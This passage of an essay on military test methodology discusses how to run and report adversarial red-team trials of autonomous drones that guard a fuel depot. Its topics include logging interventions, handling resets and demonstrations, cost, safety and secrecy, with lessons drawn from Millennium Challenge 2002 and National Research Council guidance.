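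The testers should divide the free phase at the point where Red logged its change of method. If they instead searched the results for the sharpest break, they might pick one produced by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because nine failures scattered at random among the twenty raids would all fall in the last twelve only about once in 760 tries.

The drones might also have failed because their batteries were worn or the guards were tired. The testers can check by mixing a few of the original scripted routes into the last raids. If the drones still catch the role-players on those routes, the feint probably caused the failures.

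Once Red has found the feint, the testers can script it and repeat it 40 times to get a precise success rate that another team can reproduce. This resembles the National Research Council's advice to split an operational test into a learning stage, which explores where a system does well or badly, and a confirmatory stage, which checks specific hypotheses. If engineers fix the weakness, an unscripted Red needs to attack the system again, as the retrained attackers did in the Go experiments.

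How well the drones would do in war depends on how soon the enemy finds the trick, so even the 25% is not a forecast. If the enemy takes eight raids to find it, as Red did, and the drones stop all of those raids and a quarter of the rest, they will stop 55% of the first 20 raids but only 31% of the first 100.

### A log of interventions

Control will sometimes have to interfere. Each time, it should record the time, who gave the order, what Red was about to do, what changed, why, and which later trials the change affected. Red should also give the analysts its plan before each raid, so that they have a record of any forbidden move even if Red never starts it.

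The 2024 manual requires testers to document unexpected outcomes and to record the simulations they use, but it has no such rule for orders given to Red. Millennium Challenge suggests the need for a log of those orders, since outsiders know about the orders on Red's radars mainly because Van Riper quoted them. Control should also tell the players which decisions they are free to make, so that they don't have to guess what it wants the way McCue's players did.

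The log also helps analysts handle results that control has spoiled. Suppose that in two of the last twelve raids a safety officer stopped Red because a fuel lorry was coming, and control counted both as successes for the drones. The analysts can calculate the success rate twice, counting the two raids first as successes and then as failures, and report a range of 8% to 25%. If the range is too wide to be useful, they need more raids.

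### Safety, cost and secrecy

Some safety rules may be stricter than necessary. The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the Pentagon should broaden its test safety policies for autonomous systems, since a crash may be expensive but does not kill a pilot. That could allow Red to try rougher methods against a drone than against a crewed aircraft. It would not justify endangering Red's own members, who may have to move around hazardous sites such as fuel depots in the dark.

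Cost limits the number of raids. According to the National Academies, the Army planned 30 force-on-force trials for the Longbow attack helicopter, and 15 of those used the previous version for comparison. If a system succeeds in all 15 trials, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 18% of the time. The Longbow also had 46 measures of performance. If testers compare two identical helicopters on 46 measures at the usual 5% significance threshold, they should expect about two differences that aren't real. It is better to choose a few important measures in advance.

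Staffing these tests is also expensive. McCue found that recording what everyone did in the Marine Corps's urban experiments took about a fifth of the available manpower. The guidebook suggests saving money by trying the software on a cheaper vehicle first, even a foam model aircraft. This helps find mistakes in the software's decisions, but the model will not reproduce how the real aircraft turns or what its sensors can detect.

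Control has to keep Red's plans from the developers during the test, or they will prepare for the next raid. Afterwards, the Army has to keep the weakness from its enemies, who might infer even from a bare success rate that there is a trick worth looking for. That may justify keeping the report secret, but it doesn't justify omitting the feint from the version that goes to the drones' operators and the officials who decide whether to buy them.

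Red may also win by exploiting a fault in a simulation. McCue has a good test for stand-in equipment, which is to ask what real system it would represent if it were a perfect copy. In several Marine Corps experiments, a helicopter carried the camera of a planned drone, and its pilot told the camera's operator where to look. The helicopter therefore represented a drone that had human eyesight and could hold a conversation. Testers could ask the same question about Red's tricks. If a simulated raider escapes detection by walking through a tree trunk, the analysts can set the result aside, because no equipment could let a real raider do that. If the raider escapes because the simulated cameras cannot see through a blanket, testers should make the blanket and try it outdoors. They should record the result in either case.

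### When Red wins early

Suppose the feint works in the first five free raids, with fifteen left and a general due to visit. The control staff can reset the test and continue, or declare the remaining raids a demonstration.

If control resets and lets Red keep the feint, the remaining raids measure the weakness more precisely. If control bans the feint, they measure how the drones perform against raiders who never think of one. That may also be worth knowing, but it is a different question, and pooling the results would hide the change. In the earlier example, if the drones succeeded in 18 of 20 extra raids without the feint, the pooled success rate would rise from 82% to 84% even though the weakness had not been fixed.

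A few rules make a reset safer:

- The analysts write down the first result before anyone restores anything, and they correct it later only for faults in the test.
- Control announces what each side gets back and what Red may no longer do.
- Each run has its own number and its own line in the report.
- Somebody outside the drone programme approves the reset.

The first follows McCue's advice that an early defeat must stand. The others are inferences from the 2002 exercise, in which the controllers based their count of sunken ships on how many Blue needed to continue. McCue also noticed that participants' briefings can matter as much as the written report, so they also need to include the first result. His colleagues sometimes explained a reset to young Marines as two branching streams of time, a science fiction idea that the Marines happily accepted.

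A demonstration does not test whether Blue would win. The general can watch the drones fly and the guards can practise, but nobody may count the raids as successes. Calling the event a demonstration is the honest choice when the schedule requires a particular result. Control could have done so on 29 July 2002. The paratroopers would have jumped on time, but the command could not have cited the landing as support for its concepts. Sponsors who have paid for a test may resist the change, which is another reason to agree beforehand on what would trigger it.

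Resetting is better if enough time remains and Red can keep acting freely. Control can also use part of that time to examine the weakness. The National Research Council recommends small pilot tests when a specific problem appears early in an operational test. At the depot, the testers could keep one drone over the fuel tanks whatever happens at the fence and see whether the feint still works.

### Unknown intentions and equipment

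In the guidebook, the Department of Defense overstates the benefits of adversarial testing by including "revealing likely adversary tactics" among them. Red's feint shows what raiders could do at the depot, but real raiders might bribe a guard or attack somewhere else. Control can give Red different goals, such as burning the fuel, stealing it or capturing a drone, and see how much the results change, but it cannot learn from the test which goal the enemy has.

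Unknown equipment is a little easier to allow for. The National Research Council recommends testing under somewhat more extreme conditions than troops will typically meet. In a simulation, testers can strengthen the jamming until the drones fail. If they find that the drones work until the jamming is three times as strong as expected, that result stays useful if intelligence agencies later raise their estimate of its strength. But this method works only for kinds of equipment that somebody has thought of.

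A red team that finds no weakness in twenty raids might have found one with more raids or with a device it did not have. The guidebook therefore recommends that red teams keep attacking a system after it enters service, when they can also copy what real enemies have begun to use. They cannot copy an enemy's best equipment if the enemy keeps it hidden until a war starts.
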